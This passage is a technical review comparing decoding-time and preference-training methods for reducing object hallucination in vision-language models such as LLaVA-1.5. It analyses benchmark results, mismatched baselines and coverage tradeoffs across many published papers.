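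On POPE, SID's largest reported gain under greedy decoding is on adversarial COCO questions, where LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 83.3%. SID may only have made up for a weak baseline, since Yin and colleagues got 83.6% on these questions from greedy decoding alone. The gain is also doubtful because SID's recall differs greatly between the random and adversarial sets, which should have the same questions about present objects. Recall can be calculated from accuracy and F1, and SID's figures give about 91% on the random set but only 79% on the adversarial one. In the VCD paper, recall is almost identical on both.

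The base model also answered yes at different rates in the two papers. The same calculation gives a yes ratio of about 48% on random COCO questions for Huo and colleagues, compared with 39% for Yin and colleagues. A model that already answers yes to nearly half of the questions has little accuracy to gain from answering yes more often. This could explain why VCD lowered accuracy from 88.8% to 87.8% for Huo and colleagues but raised it from 87.1% to 88.6% for Yin and colleagues.

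Huo and colleagues defend testing under sampling on the grounds that most models use it by default. But the constraint alone removes much of the harm that sampling does, without a second pass.

On MME with greedy decoding, SID scored 1,520, compared with 1,511 for the base model, while VCD scored 1,489 and ICD 1,473. But Yin and colleagues found that SID lowered the MME score from 1,475 to 1,396.

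### A newer method without a greedy baseline

Tong, Xia and Zhou (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding*, introduce LayerCD. Features from the first layer of the image encoder capture edges and colors but little about objects, so a model that sees only these should make more mistakes to subtract. They tested LayerCD on POPE with sampling and gave no greedy results. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO, greedy scores are available from Yin and colleagues:

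| Questions | Sampling | VCD, sampled | LayerCD, sampled | Greedy (Yin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.2 | 82.3 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Popular | 81.8 | 81.0 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 78.3 | 82.1 | 83.6 |

LayerCD improves on sampling by 2.4 to 3.1 points, but plain greedy decoding beats LayerCD by another 1.3 to 1.6. These results come from different papers, but their sampled baselines differ by about a point at most, so the comparison is reasonably reliable. It doesn't show whether LayerCD would improve greedy decoding.

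VCD did worse than ordinary sampling in these runs, lowering recall on random questions from 72.6% to 67.9%. In the original paper, VCD raised recall from 72.8% to 83.3% with the same model, kind of questions and decoding rule. VCD therefore does not always push the model towards answering yes, and the effect may depend on details such as the amount of noise.

LayerCD's largest gains are on two newer models, but one of the baselines is implausibly low. Molmo-7B-D, an open model, answered only 45.7% of the random questions correctly with ordinary sampling, and LayerCD raised this to 60.8%. A capable model shouldn't do worse than guessing on whether an object is in a photograph, so the test may have had a problem with the prompt or with how the code read the answers. Tong and colleagues attribute the low recall to training data that biases the models towards answering no. If they are right,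 a method could greatly improve this model's score just by making it answer yes more often, and with LayerCD its share of yes answers did rise from about 24% to 40%.

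## Do penalty-based decoding and other training-free methods hold up under matched settings?

Many of these methods still beat a baseline with the same decoding rule and token limit, but often by much less than their papers suggest. OPERA, the best-known penalty-based method, clearly beats beam search on some models, but on LLaVA-1.5-7B it is hardly better than greedy decoding. Some methods that change the model's internal states lower CHAIR_S by 20 points or more under any decoding rule. But where researchers also measured coverage, most of the large reductions came with captions that mentioned fewer real objects.

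### How OPERA works

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe in *OPERA* that some tokens with little meaning of their own, such as full stops, receive heavy attention from every token that follows. They think the model uses these tokens as summaries of the text so far, then relies on the summaries and neglects the image, which they call over-trust. For example, a sentence about a road can lead the model to mention cars that aren't there.

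The evidence comes from captions of 5,000 COCO images, split at the summary tokens. The parts with more summary tokens before them had higher CHAIR scores. But those parts also come later in the caption, where hallucinations are more common anyway, so this doesn't show that summary tokens are the cause.

OPERA penalizes the pattern during beam search:

1. For each of five partial texts (beams), take the five most probable next tokens as candidates.
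2. For each candidate, look at the attention among the most recent tokens of the answer, leaving out the image and the prompt. If ω_ij is the attention from token i to an earlier token j, the penalty is φ = max_j ∏_{i≥j} 50ω_ij.
3. Subtract φ from the candidate's score. This also lowers the total for its beam, so a text with a strong pattern tends to lose to the others.
4. Record which position j gave the maximum. If the same position comes up at least 15 times among the recent tokens, delete everything after it and pick a different next token there.

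Multiplying the attention weights by 50 separates strong attention from weak. If a full stop has a weight of 0.04 in each of five successive steps, each scaled weight is 2 and their product is 32. If the weight is 0.01, each scaled weight is 0.5 and the product is about 0.03.

The pattern becomes visible only several tokens after the summary token, when the hallucination may already be in the text. Beam search helps because it keeps other candidate texts that OPERA can choose instead. If all the beams show the pattern, OPERA uses the rollback in step 4. It can roll back to the same position at most five times.

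Without the penalty and the rollback, OPERA is ordinary beam search, so its fair baseline is beam search with five beams. If OPERA were compared with greedy decoding or sampling, the difference in scores would include any effect of beam search itself.

### OPERA against beam search

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, reran OPERA against beam search with five beams. Both papers used 500 COCO images and a limit of 512 tokens. These are the CHAIR_S scores:

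| Model | Greedy, original | Beam search, original | OPERA, original | Greedy, rerun | Beam search, rerun | OPERA, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 44.6 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 45.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 26.2 | 35.2 | 33.0 | 26.8 |
| Shikra | 55.8 | 50.4 | 36.2 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 39.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 55.6 | 46.4 | 38.0 | 37.8 | 50.2 |

The rerun confirms OPERA's lead over beam search on the first three models. On LLaVA-1.5 the lead is about 4 points, but beam search does worse than greedy decoding there, so OPERA beats greedy decoding by only 0.4 points in one paper and 1.2 in the other. Xing and colleagues also found that OPERA did better than beam search but no better than greedy decoding. Switching from beam search to greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5 could bring nearly the same improvement as OPERA, and greedy decoding takes much less compute. On Shikra,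 OPERA beats both beam search and greedy decoding by a wide margin.

The result reverses on InstructBLIP. OPERA's scores in the two papers are fairly close, but the beam search scores differ by 18 points. The prompts differed slightly, and this model's caption length varies greatly with the prompt. That could explain why the beam search baseline was lower in the rerun, but not why OPERA's score didn't fall too.

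OPERA's gain also depends on its settings. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S was 41.2 with two candidates per beam. With eight, it was 49.0, slightly worse than beam search. Huang and colleagues used five candidates for every model, so they didn't tune this setting to improve OPERA's score on LLaVA-1.5.

Almost all of OPERA's apparent gain on yes/no questions can come from beam search. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, An, Tian and colleagues (2024) found that OPERA's average accuracy on POPE was 4.4 points higher than a sampled baseline's for LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues found the same lead over sampling, 85.7% against 81.3%, but plain beam search reached 85.5%, so OPERA's penalty and rollback added 0.2 points. Huang and colleagues expected little from OPERA on such short answers because the attention pattern it penalizes has hardly any time to form.

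### Steering with the image

Li and colleagues' own method, VISTA, changes the model's internal states. It runs the prompt with and without the image and takes the difference between the states at each layer. It then adds a small multiple of this difference to the model's state at every generation step to keep the image's influence from fading. It also mixes in token scores from the layers just before the last one, where words for objects and attributes tend to rank higher.

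They tested VISTA with three decoding rules, each time against a baseline with the same rule. These are the CHAIR_S scores without and with VISTA:

| Model | Greedy | Beam search | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.4 → 20.4 | 49.0 → 17.4 | 53.2 → 24.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.2 → 19.8 | 33.0 → 18.4 | 34.8 → 18.4 |
| Shikra | 56.8 → 31.4 | 53.8 → 32.2 | 56.4 → 31.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 38.0 → 27.4 | 37.8 → 26.8 | 46.6 → 29.4 |

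Decoding can't explain these gains, because VISTA with sampling beats greedy decoding without VISTA on every model. The choice of baseline still affects the size of the gain, most of all on InstructBLIP, where it is 10.6 points under greedy decoding and 17.2 under sampling.

The baseline matters much more on yes/no questions. VISTA raises LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy by 4.1 points under sampling, 1.4 under greedy decoding and 0.4 under beam search. On MME, it adds 113 points under sampling and 20 under greedy decoding. VISTA with sampling (1,739) scores below plain greedy decoding (1,752). Li and colleagues also cut the steering strength for LLaVA-1.5 from 0.17 to 0.01 on POPE, so the POPE and caption results come from interventions of quite different strength.

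The VISTA caption table includes neither recall nor caption length. With VISTA and greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIR_S of 20.4 and a CHAIR_I of 6.9. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 20.6 and 6.2 with greedy decoding and a 64-token limit. Shorter captions can therefore produce scores about as low as VISTA's without better recognition. This doesn't mean that VISTA lowers its scores by shortening captions. Li and colleagues checked an F1 score when they chose VISTA's settings, and on Shikra the F1 score stayed above 72 over a broad range of settings.

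Two other steering methods show why length and recall matter. Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, all with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens:

| Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 15.3 | 96.1 |
| VCD | 51.5 | 15.9 | 97.8 |
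| M3ID | 49.5 | 14.0 | 94.2 |
| ONLY | 50.0 | 14.2 | 93.4 |
| AGLA | 50.5 | 13.9 | 95.0 |
| VTI | 36.0 | 15.6 | 78.3 |
| EGDR | 29.0 | 13.6 | 87.6 |

VTI lowers CHAIR_S by a third, but the share of wrong object mentions rises slightly. The captions probably name fewer objects.

EGDR, Alvi and colleagues' own method, adds a steering vector only when the model's state points away from the image, and intervenes more readily if the model was uncertain about the previous token. It lowers CHAIR_S by 45% but CHAIR_I by only 11%. If errors were independent, these scores would imply that captions contain about half as many object mentions with EGDR as without it. The paper doesn't report recall, which would show whether the captions leave out more of the objects in the image.

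As a control, Alvi and colleagues compared EGDR, which intervenes at 58% of steps, with a fixed rule that intervenes equally often. The fixed rule scored 30.5 on CHAIR_S, only 1.5 points worse than EGDR, so the gain from EGDR's better timing is small. They describe their scores as averages over ten sets of 500 images, but every CHAIR_S figure is a multiple of 0.5, as one would expect from only 200 captions. If there were only 200, the 1.5-point difference would amount to three captions.

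### AGLA and the temperature hidden in its formula

AGLA, introduced by An and colleagues, uses a second model to find the parts of the image that are relevant to the prompt and blacks out much of the rest. The vision-language model then processes both the original and the masked image. Unlike VCD, AGLA adds the two sets of scores:

z_AGLA(y) = z(y) + 2z′(y)

If the masking makes no difference, so that z′ = z, the sum is 3z. Sampling from it is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/3, which cubes the probabilities and then rescales them. A model that gives one of two answers a probability of 80% would then pick it 98% of the time. An and colleagues also use a strict plausibility constraint of 0.5, which would remove the other answer in this example. AGLA therefore makes sampling more like greedy decoding even if the masked image adds no information. An and colleagues describe the method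 as a form of adaptive temperature.

Their tests with different decoding rules fit this explanation. The figures are LLaVA-1.5's accuracies on POPE's adversarial questions about COCO images:

| Decoding rule | Without AGLA | With AGLA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 50 | 78.50 | 83.80 | 5.30 |
| Direct sampling | 78.96 | 83.87 | 4.91 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 80.13 | 84.23 | 4.10 |
| Top-k 50, temperature 0.5 | 80.60 | 84.33 | 3.73 |
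| Top-p 0.7, temperature 0.5 | 81.50 | 84.50 | 3.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 81.77 | 84.33 | 2.56 |
| Greedy | 83.63 | 85.00 | 1.37 |

Accuracy varies by 1.2 points across decoding rules with AGLA and by 5.1 points without it. AGLA's gain is nearly four times as large with top-k sampling as with greedy decoding, mostly because the baseline is less accurate with top-k sampling.

The 1.4-point gain under greedy decoding is better evidence for the method, because tripling all the scores can't change which one is highest. Precision and recall both rise, so AGLA isn't just making the model say yes more often, as VCD does. The gain amounts to about 41 of 3,000 questions.

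Another test supports the same reading. On the popular questions, AGLA raised accuracy from 81.9% under direct sampling to 86.1%. When An and colleagues masked random pixels instead of irrelevant ones, accuracy was still 83.6%, so about 40% of the gain didn't depend on finding the relevant part of the image.

For captions, three papers give three different answers about AGLA's effect on LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S:

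| Test | Baseline decoding | AGLA decoding | Without AGLA | With AGLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Sampling | Sampling | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| Alvi and colleagues | Greedy | Greedy | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| Fazli and colleagues | Greedy | Sampling by default | 46.6 | 55.2 |

AGLA looks good against a sampled baseline and slightly helpful when both runs are greedy, but harmful when AGLA is sampled and the baseline is greedy. Sampling may not explain all of the harm in the last row, because AGLA's low effective temperature should limit the effect of sampling.

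### Six methods with coverage alongside

Fazli and colleagues tested six methods on three models and reported a measure of coverage with each hallucination score. VCD and M3ID are contrastive, and M3ID's second pass leaves out the image. AGLA and CAAC adjust attention to the image, while CEI and AFTER change internal states. The table gives CHAIR_S and recall on 500 COCO images, with a limit of 512 tokens.

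| Method | LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR_S | Recall | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S | Recall | InstructBLIP, CHAIR_S | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 64.7 | 46.6 | 79.6 | 50.8 | 75.7 |
| VCD | 42.6 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 80.0 | 59.2 | 74.8 |
| M3ID | 40.8 | 65.2 | 56.2 | 82.2 | 69.8 | 74.0 |
| AGLA | 29.6 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 51.0 | 72.4 |
| CAAC | 30.0 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 74.4 | 38.6 | 72.8 |
| CEI | 30.6 | 64.5 | 31.0 | 68.6 | 30.4 | 69.2 |
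| AFTER | 25.8 | 62.9 | 39.6 | 76.5 | 30.6 | 69.4 |

Versions with fewer hallucinations usually name fewer real objects. On LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation between CHAIR_S and recall is 0.73, but with only seven points, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.96. The correlation is also positive on the other two models, at 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP.

CAAC and CEI, both developed by Fazli and colleagues, kept recall steady on LLaVA-NeXT, but their gains of 3.0 and 2.4 points are small enough to be due to chance. On LLaVA-1.5 the gains are much larger, but these two methods also have the lowest recall. Lee's early stopping gave the base LLaVA-1.5 model a lower score, 22.4, at about the same recall as CEI, so CEI's 31.0 at 68.6% recall isn't impressive.

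Fazli and colleagues found that VCD and M3ID raised both CHAIR_S and recall on the two LLaVA models, and concluded that contrastive decoding makes models describe too much. This conclusion is doubtful because their appendix specifies greedy decoding only for the baseline. When other researchers used greedy decoding for LLaVA-1.5 throughout, the increase in CHAIR_S largely disappeared. VCD raised CHAIR_S by 1.0 in Li and colleagues' tests and lowered it by 1.5 in Alvi and colleagues' tests, where M3ID lowered it by 3.5. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found reductions of 4.0 for VCD and 4.3 for M3ID, with shorter captions and slightly lower recall. Unmatched sampling could therefore explain much of the increase in CHAIR_S, but probably not the higher recall, because sampling usually leaves recall unchanged or lowers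 it.

The methods look slightly better on AMBER. On LLaVA-NeXT, Hal and Cover have a correlation of 0.70. But on LLaVA-1.5, CAAC lowered Hal from 31.3 to 23.0 while Cover only fell from 48.7 to 48.3. AFTER lowered Hal by one point and raised Cover to 51.4. AFTER's result is less convincing because it uses a small network trained on AMBER data, so it also isn't strictly training-free.

Fazli and colleagues also used MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require the image, to check whether the methods damage other abilities. Overall accuracy rose in 5 of the 18 method-model pairs, and no method improved more than one model. Most changes were within two points, about what would be expected by chance. The clearest losses were on InstructBLIP, where VCD and CEI lowered accuracy from 32.0% to about 28.5%.

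However, MMStar is a weak test for these models, because the base models score only 32 to 34% and guessing would get 25%. With AGLA, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on science and technology questions fell from 25.2% to 14.8%, well below guessing. That may reflect a problem with the answer format more than a loss of knowledge.

### What a fixed token limit controls

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, looked for the attention heads most closely linked to hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model has 1,024 heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. They ranked the heads by how much attention to the image drops around hallucinated objects, then switched off candidates one at a time and selected the 32 with the largest effect on the probability of hallucinated words.

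They used these heads to train a small adapter that changes only those heads, with short COCO reference captions as the preferred answers. They also used them in a training-free controller, which computes g, the share of the heads' attention that goes to the image, at each step. If g is below 0.08, the controller lowers the score of every object word by 10 × (0.08 − g). The reduction is at most 0.8, which cuts an object word's odds against a non-object word by about half.

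On 400 COCO images, the adapter and controller together lowered CHAIR_S from 37.0 to 23.0, but mean caption length also fell from 61.1 to 29.6 words and recall from 0.78 to 0.70. To test whether shorter captions explained the lower score, Sandhu and colleagues compared the versions at three token limits. Each cell gives CHAIR_S and, in brackets, the mean length in words.

| Limit | Base model | Controller alone | Adapter and controller |
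|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0 (49.5) | 26.8 (49.3) | 21.5 (27.9) |
| 80 | 36.5 (60.8) | 31.0 (62.1) | 23.0 (29.6) |
| 128 | 51.3 (84.2) | 49.3 (83.9) | 21.5 (43.7) |

A fixed token limit stops the base model from writing far past the point where the treated model ends, but it doesn't make the captions equally long. Even with a 64-token limit, the base model writes 1.8 times as many words as the treated one. If the base model's risk of hallucination per word were constant, its captions would have a CHAIR_S of about 17% at 28 words, better than the treated model's 21.5%.

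Length isn't a fair basis for comparison here either, because training on COCO's compact captions may have taught the model to name more objects per word. Recall would be better, but Sandhu and colleagues don't report it for each token limit. Without the base model's recall at 64 tokens, we can't tell how much of the remaining gain comes from naming fewer objects.

They also argue that the growing gap between the versions shows the base model drifting away from the image as it writes. But the treated model's rows are hard to interpret. With greedy decoding and the same weights, raising the token limit can't shorten a caption or remove a hallucination. Yet with the adapter alone, mean length fell from 28.4 words at 64 tokens to 27.6 at 80, and CHAIR_S fell from 26.5 at 80 tokens to 22.3 at 128. Something besides the limit must have changed between these runs.

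The controller is the only training-free part. Used alone, it lowers CHAIR_S by 1 to 6 points, depending on the limit, without shortening captions. In the main comparison, its effect on CHAIR_I could be due to chance. The choice of heads seems to matter for the adapter. On 200 other images, an adapter on randomly chosen heads left CHAIR_S at 40%, while the one on the selected heads lowered it to 10%.

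### A gain that doesn't come from stopping early

Wang and colleagues separate early stopping from the rest of their method, GACD. At each step, GACD measures how strongly a small change to each input token would affect the next-token scores. If the text has more influence than the image, a contrastive step strengthens the image's influence. Before a noun, this step mainly strengthens the parts of the image not linked to objects already named, so that mentioning a chair doesn't automatically lead to mentioning a table. The early-stopping rule ends the caption when the image has too little influence on what would follow.

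All of these runs used greedy decoding and a limit of 256 tokens:

| Model | Version | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Base | 48.8 | 13.4 | 78.6 | 99.8 |
| | GACD without early stopping | 46.2 | 11.3 | 79.4 | 95.5 |
| | Full GACD | 41.0 | 10.9 | 77.3 | 85.0 |
| InstructBLIP | Base | 57.8 | 16.5 | 73.6 | 101.3 |
| | GACD without early stopping | 53.2 | 14.0 | 74.6 | 105.7 |
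| | Full GACD | 47.4 | 13.4 | 72.3 | 93.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Base | 59.2 | 17.6 | 75.8 | 105.3 |
| | GACD without early stopping | 52.3 | 14.2 | 78.0 | 95.5 |
| | Full GACD | 45.0 | 12.4 | 74.9 | 83.5 |

Early stopping provides half to two thirds of GACD's reduction in CHAIR_S, but it lowers recall. The rest of the method lowers both CHAIR scores and raises recall on all three models, which shortening the base model's captions couldn't do. On LLaVA-1.5, it lowers CHAIR_S by only 2.6 points, and GACD takes about twice as long to run as ordinary decoding.

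GACD also improved AMBER results on the newer models LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2. Hal fell by 1.2 to 10.1 points, and Cover rose by 0.2 to 1.6 points. For LLaVA-1.5, the AMBER baseline matches the original benchmark paper's CHAIR, Cover and Hal figures, so Wang and colleagues probably copied it from there. The COCO results are therefore safer evidence for that model.

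## How do preference training and training-free methods compare on the same test?

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the strongest preference-trained versions hallucinate far less than the base model does with VCD, OPERA or similar decoding methods. The gap is too large for sampling or a change of prompt to explain. Older trained versions such as HA-DPO have no clear lead over these decoding methods. Reward-guided decoding, which doesn't change the model's weights, beats every trained version in its own comparison, but that comparison leaves out the strongest ones. The method also generates 30 candidates for every sentence it keeps.

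### Where the published scores come from

Tables that include both families often mix scores that researchers measured themselves with scores they copied from earlier papers. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, give the decoding rule for each row and a question mark where they couldn't determine it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, introduce a trained version called OPA-DPO. They retested rivals that had public checkpoints with greedy decoding and marked the scores they copied. For eight preference-trained methods, the scores in circulation have these origins:

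| Method | Origin of the scores | Benchmarks | Decoding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | Rerun by Mañas and colleagues | COCO, AMBER | Greedy |
| LLaVA-RLHF, RLAIF-V, HA-DPO, POVID | Rerun by Yang and colleagues | AMBER, Object HalBench, MMHal-Bench, POPE | Greedy |
| HA-DPO | Copied by Mañas and colleagues | COCO, AMBER | Beam search, width 5 |
| CSR | Quoted by Mañas and colleagues | COCO | Beam search, width 5 |
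| POVID | Quoted by Mañas and colleagues | COCO | Unclear |
| RLHF-V (13B model) | Copied by Yang and colleagues | AMBER, MMHal-Bench | That of the earlier paper |
| OPA-DPO | Its developers' own test | AMBER, Object HalBench, MMHal-Bench, POPE | Greedy |
| CHAIR-DPO | Its developers' own test | COCO, AMBER, Object HalBench | Not stated |

The prompts also differ. Mañas and colleagues ask LLaVA-1.5 to "Describe this image in detail", while AMBER's standard prompt is "Describe this image." MMHal-Bench uses GPT-4, and Object HalBench uses GPT-3.5 in the CHAIR-DPO tests. Compagnoni and colleagues, who developed CHAIR-DPO, don't state a token limit or say which rival methods' scores they measured themselves. Their POVID scores match those from Yang and colleagues' retest after rounding, so they probably copied them from there.

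A score can end up under the wrong benchmark when one paper copies it from another. For HALVA, which trains a model against individual hallucinated phrases, both Mañas and colleagues and Compagnoni and colleagues list scores of 41.4 and 11.7 under COCO captions, but Yang and colleagues list the same scores under Object HalBench. The papers also disagree about mDPO's scores of 35.7 and 9.8, which Mañas and colleagues list under COCO captions and the other two papers list under Object HalBench. The two benchmarks use different images and different ways of finding objects.

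The retests also show that a method's score can vary considerably between runs. HA-DPO's copied AMBER CHAIR score is 6.7, but Yang and colleagues got 7.8 with greedy decoding, slightly worse than the base model's 7.7. POVID has a CHAIR_I of 5.4 in Mañas and colleagues' table, but 13.7 in Lee's greedy test of the public checkpoint.

### Hallucination and coverage side by side

Compagnoni and colleagues provide the broadest comparison that includes coverage. Besides OPERA, their table includes the training-free methods DoLa and Woodpecker. DoLa contrasts the predictions of the language model's later layers with those of its earlier ones, while Woodpecker uses GPT-3.5 to correct the finished answer. "EOS" is Yue and colleagues' training method, which teaches a model when to stop and uses no preference pairs. All rows are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

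| Method | Type | AMBER CHAIR | Cover | Hal | COCO CHAIR_S | COCO CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.6 | 51.7 | 35.0 | 50.6 | 13.9 |
| DoLa | Training-free | 7.6 | 51.6 | 36.0 | 51.6 | 14.1 |
| OPERA | Training-free | 7.3 | 49.6 | 32.0 | 47.8 | 14.6 |
| Woodpecker | Training-free | 6.9 | 48.9 | 30.4 | 45.8 | 14.8 |
| EOS | Other training | 5.1 | 49.1 | 22.7 | 36.8 | 11.3 |
| HA-DPO | Preference | 6.7 | 49.8 | 30.9 | 38.2 | 11.0 |
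| HALVA | Preference | 6.6 | 53.0 | 32.2 | 41.4 | 11.7 |
| mDPO | Preference | 4.4 | 52.4 | 24.5 | | |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | Preference | 3.8 | 48.7 | 18.4 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | Preference | 3.0 | 46.6 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 3.6 |

Comparing methods is most useful when their coverage is similar. Woodpecker and the milder version of CHAIR-DPO have Cover scores of 48.9 and 48.7, but 30.4% of Woodpecker's answers contain a hallucination, compared with 18.4% of CHAIR-DPO's. mDPO has better hallucination and coverage scores than all three training-free methods.

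Compagnoni and colleagues repeated the test on LLaVA-MORE-8B, which combines LLaVA-1.5's design with a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Woodpecker and the milder CHAIR-DPO both have a Cover score of 50.7 on this model, but CHAIR-DPO has a lower Hal score (17.1 versus 36.7) and a lower CHAIR score (3.4 versus 7.4). Preference training therefore does better on this model too, and lower coverage can't be the reason.

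A low hallucination score can come with a large drop in coverage, which a ranking by Hal alone would miss. REVERSE, another fine-tuned version in the table, has the lowest Hal score on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 10.2, but its Cover is only 26.9, about half that of the base model.

Two newer comparisons, one by Nam and Jeong and one by Ko and colleagues, include more of the commonly compared methods but don't report coverage. The Object HalBench columns show the share of answers that contain a hallucination.

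| LLaVA-1.5-7B with | Object HalBench, Nam and Jeong | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal | Object HalBench, Ko and colleagues | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 51.3 | 7.9 | 36.8 | 52.7 | 8.4 | 35.5 |
| VCD | 50.6 | 8.1 | 37.9 | 51.3 | 9.1 | 39.8 |
| DoLa | 44.3 | 6.5 | 28.5 | 44.0 | 6.2 | 27.7 |
| OPERA | 42.0 | 5.8 | 27.7 | 45.3 | 6.5 | 28.5 |
| HA-DPO | 39.0 | 6.6 | 30.9 | 37.0 | 6.7 | 30.9 |
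| POVID | 31.6 | 5.4 | 28.7 | 33.4 | 5.3 | 28.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 8.6 | 2.9 | 15.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 15.7 |
| The paper's own training | 4.0 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 13.8 |

RLAIF-V and the two papers' own methods, ViPSy and C²-DPO, score much better than every training-free method in both tables. HA-DPO and POVID also beat the training-free methods on Object HalBench, but OPERA and DoLa, both training-free, have lower Hal scores than either of them on AMBER.

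Even the lead on Object HalBench is uncertain. In Yang and colleagues' greedy retest, HA-DPO lowered the base model's score of 55.7 by only 1.7 points and POVID lowered it by 5.0, whereas Nam and Jeong's table implies reductions of 12.3 and 19.7. But RLAIF-V lowered the score by about 40 points in the retest and by 43 to 45 in the other two papers, so its ranking doesn't depend on whose scores one uses.

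OPERA's AMBER results in Ko and colleagues' table are identical to DoLa's in Nam and Jeong's table, including a third metric that the table above omits. Someone may have copied the scores and switched the labels. This wouldn't affect the comparison between preference training and training-free methods, because OPERA and DoLa are both training-free, but it makes their ranking relative to each other unreliable.

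### Why trained versions differ so much

The trained versions differ more from one another than their average differs from OPERA. LLaVA-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward model, hallucinates more than the base model in all three papers that report AMBER scores for it. In Mañas and colleagues' run, its captions were longer than the base model's (120 words on average, compared with 90), and its Hal score (48.7, compared with 31.8) and Cover score (53.0, compared with 49.3) were both higher.

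Yang and colleagues trace much of the variation in DPO methods to the source of the preferred answers. DPO's objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

If an expert or GPT-4V writes a corrected answer that the reference model would almost never produce, π_ref(y) is close to zero, so giving that answer any appreciable probability makes its term in the sum large. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn such answers through DPO. That is too strong mathematically, because a language model gives every text some probability, but they did find that ordinary DPO hardly changed the probability of 200 heavily revised answers.

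Their remedy is to first fine-tune the model on the corrected answers, which makes those answers likely, and then apply DPO. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding the fine-tuning step lowered the AMBER CHAIR score from 3.8 to 2.2 and Hal from 22.6 to 11.6, compared with DPO alone on the same data. Cover, the share of real objects named, was nearly the same with the step (47.9) as without it (48.0), so greater caution doesn't explain the lower scores. Both versions have lower coverage than the base model, which scores 51.6.

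This account fits RLAIF-V's strong results, since RLAIF-V takes both answers in each pair from the model itself. HA-DPO pairs the model's answers with corrected versions, and POVID inserts errors into correct answers, so both train partly on text that the model would be unlikely to write.

The base model matters too. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the same collection of 180,000 pairs. Their method has other models estimate how easy each pair is to tell apart, and gives the easy pairs less influence. These are the AMBER results:

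| Model | Version | CHAIR | Cover | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Base | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| | DPO | 5.5 | 58.4 | 35.7 |
| | DA-DPO | 4.3 | 57.4 | 28.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Base | 8.4 | 74.8 | 70.4 |
| | DPO | 7.7 | 66.5 | 59.0 |
| | DA-DPO | 7.0 | 64.1 | 51.8 |

The preference training raised coverage on the older model but lowered it by 8 to 11 points on the newer one, LLaVA-OneVision. Before training, LLaVA-OneVision already named three quarters of the annotated objects, so the preferred answers may have been less complete than its own. Results from LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore don't establish how much coverage a newer model would lose. These tables also don't show which type of method would perform better on a newer model, because Qiu and colleagues include no training-free methods, and Nam and Jeong include none in their tests on newer models.

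### Is the gap larger than the settings can produce?

The gap between the strongest trained versions and OPERA is larger than a change of setting would produce, unless the token limits differed greatly. The first three rows below show how much a change of setting moves the base model's AMBER scores. The last three show how much a trained version differs from OPERA in Nam and Jeong's table.

| Change on LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR | Hal |
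|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 0.7 (Nam and Jeong) | +1.4 | +4.9 |
| Greedy decoding to beam search, width 30 (Mañas and colleagues) | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Prompt that also asks for the desired qualities (Mañas and colleagues) | −0.9 | −2.7 |
| OPERA to HA-DPO | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| OPERA to RLAIF-V | −2.9 | −11.9 |
| OPERA to ViPSy | −4.0 | −18.1 |

The difference between OPERA and HA-DPO is smaller than the effect of sampling, so it is weak evidence about either method. RLAIF-V's lead is more than twice the effect of sampling. A beam width of 30 changes the CHAIR score by even more, but few papers use so wide a search.

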